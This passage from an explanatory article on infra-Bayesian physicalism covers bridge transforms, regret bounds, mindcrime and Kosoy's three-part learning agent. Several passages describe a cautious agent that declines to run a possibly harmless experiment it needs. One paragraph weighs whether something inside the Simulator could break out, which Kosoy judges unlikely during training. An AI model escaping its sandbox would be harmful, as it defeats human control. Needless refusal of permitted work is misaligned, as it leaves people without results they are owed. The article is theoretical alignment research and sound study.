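The two beliefs have no pair in common. With the original transform, the coarse description would have allowed all four pairs, and the fine one would have narrowed them to two.

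The earlier defence doesn't help here, because nothing in the world has changed and the agent hasn't worked anything out. The coarse belief is wrong because the hypothesis left something out.

Refinement can reverse only the conclusion that S doesn't run. Every measure in CBr(Θ) also belongs to Br(Θ), and under the original transform, certainty that a program runs carries over to every narrower or more detailed hypothesis. So if an agent with the conservative transform is certain that S runs, it stays certain under every refinement. The conclusion that S doesn't run always remains provisional, because refinement has no natural end.

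The agent can hedge by holding several hypotheses at once. If the agent that disliked S gives 1 percent of its prior to a hypothesis on which the first button secretly starts S, its average loss is 1 under the original transform, but 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 under the conservative one. The conservative transform weights hidden computations by how probable the agent finds them. Most people would treat the suggestion that there are minds in agony inside quarks the same way.

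However, that probability has to come from the prior. If a coarse and a fine hypothesis predict the same observations, evidence cannot distinguish them, and a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more probability will often favour the coarse one because it leaves things out. The agent then believes that nothing suffers at the smaller scale mainly because describing that scale would take more bits.

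It is an open problem which properties single out one bridge transform. Ogren hopes that solving it could lead to a better definition or more confidence in an existing one. The solution would still require a choice, because no list of properties can include both refinement properties and the ability to conclude that a program isn't running.

### Can such an agent learn?

Learning theorists measure how well an agent learns by its regret, the extra loss it incurs compared with the best policy available to someone who knew the true hypothesis from the start. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some limit, and usually that the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

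As of April 2025, there were no regret bounds for physicalist agents under either transform. Ogren considered this missing link to learning theory the biggest gap left in the framework once monotonicity was dealt with. The first step is to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible. Ogren sees regret bounds as important for AI alignment because they would be a critical part of any proof that an agent is safe.

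Kosoy doubts that the new transform removes the whole basis for the monotonicity principle. She thinks the principle reflects a limit on learning that still applies: an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. She expects this to limit which "frequentist guarantees" can be proved, meaning guarantees that hold whichever hypothesis is true, not just on average over the prior.

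For example, suppose the agent gives a 1 percent probability to a computer running a different suffering mind each day, in a layer that the agent can't observe. Each mind would add 1 to the loss, and a shield that prevents them would add 0.05 a day. Going without the shield has an expected loss of 0.01 a day, so the agent doesn't use it. If the minds are real, the agent's loss is 0.95 a day higher than it would be with the shield. The agent never learns this, so its average regret doesn't shrink over time.

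In 2021, Kosoy and Appel thought that low regret should be achievable if an experiment that adds little loss could reveal the true hypothesis, but here no experiment can reveal it. With the original transform, if the truth is a more detailed version of the agent's hypothesis, the loss the agent calculated is still an upper limit, because the refinement properties hold. With the conservative transform, an agent can calculate a loss of 0 and incur a loss of 1. This is one specific way the damage that Kosoy and Appel expected can occur, although nobody has shown how often it would matter.

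### Experiments that might hurt someone

An agent that can object to computations may also refuse to carry out experiments it needs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* raises this problem in connection with mindcrime, the harm a reasoner does to minds it simulates. A monotone agent does not have this problem because it does not object to running any computation.

Suppose that running a program would reduce the agent's lifetime loss by 0.5, but there is a 10 percent chance that the program contains a suffering mind, which would add 10 to the loss. The expected harm is 1, which exceeds the benefit, so the agent doesn't run the program. If the program is in fact harmless, the agent misses out on the 0.5 reduction. It could discover its mistake by running the program, but it won't run it. Heuristics may be enough to identify harmless programs in easy cases, but not in every case.

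Ogren tentatively suggests restoring a little willingness to risk mindcrime, for example by making the agent unconcerned about what it simulates on one trusted computer. The agent would then run the program and learn from it, but would not count any suffering mind the program contained.

A loss on (*y*, α) can't express this exemption directly, because α doesn't record where a computation runs. Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning that gets a similar effect by changing how the agent compares policies. Her agent has three parts:

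- The Simulator is a computer that runs whatever computational experiments it receives.
- The Learner chooses the experiments, reads the results and finally writes a program.
- The Controller runs that program and is the only part in contact with the outside world.

To compare two ways the Learner might behave, the agent supposes, for each one, only that the whole system responds to the outside world as it would if the Learner behaved that way. It doesn't suppose that the Learner itself behaves that way during the current round of training. The experiments then matter only through the program the Controller ends up with, so their physical side effects and any suffering in them don't count.

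Kosoy's reason for the exemption is that learning needs unlimited experimentation, which is usually impossible if every side effect counts. She defends it with a fairness principle from decision theory, which says to judge an agent by its decisions and not by the thought process that led to them. This rule is sensible for comparing decision procedures, but it is much less convincing when the thought process contains someone who is being hurt, since the harm doesn't depend on whether anyone is judging the agent.

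She also considers whether ignoring side effects could be dangerous in other ways, for instance if something inside the Simulator tried to break out. She thinks this is unlikely during training, because the system receives no observations from outside and so has little chance to learn how to mount a cyberattack. During deployment, the agent does take into account what the Controller's program does.

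Kosoy says that an agent under this definition generally can't learn which physical hypothesis is true, because the world contains traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo. If it has enough computing power, it can learn facts about computable mathematics and use them to plan with a fixed prior about physics. The Learner also has to choose some of its experiments at random, because otherwise, in the worst case, the programs could behave unusually in exactly the instances it was going to sample.

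Kosoy's criterion requires the agent's average regret to approach zero as the computing time available for training grows. The rate should depend on how complex the true mathematical hypothesis is and how much computing is needed to test it. She proposes this as a standard but does not prove that any agent meets it.

### Giving the user a special position

Kosoy sketches a "transcartesian" AI, which reasons from the user's privileged viewpoint but still regards itself as an ordinary part of the universe. This design offers another way to escape the principle, without a new bridge transform.

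Each of the AI's hypotheses must include a translation from the physical state to the user's history of actions and observations, and the actions in that history must match what the user's program returns. The loss then depends on the history and can take any value, because the monotonicity principle restricts only losses that depend on α. An AI serving the prisoner could accept that he prefers death to torture.

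The translation is a bridge rule, so it has the same difficulties as before, but for the user's viewpoint instead of the AI's. The hypotheses become more complex, and the AI may come to believe it is living in a simulation when a physicalist would find that unlikely. Kosoy doesn't regard this as an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis convincing.

This way around the principle doesn't help the donor, because her own history is the same whether or not the distant mind runs. Kosoy allows for hybrid losses that depend on both the user's history and which computations run, but they must be monotone in which computations run. An AI with such a loss could share the donor's interest in distant minds, but not her wish that this one never start.
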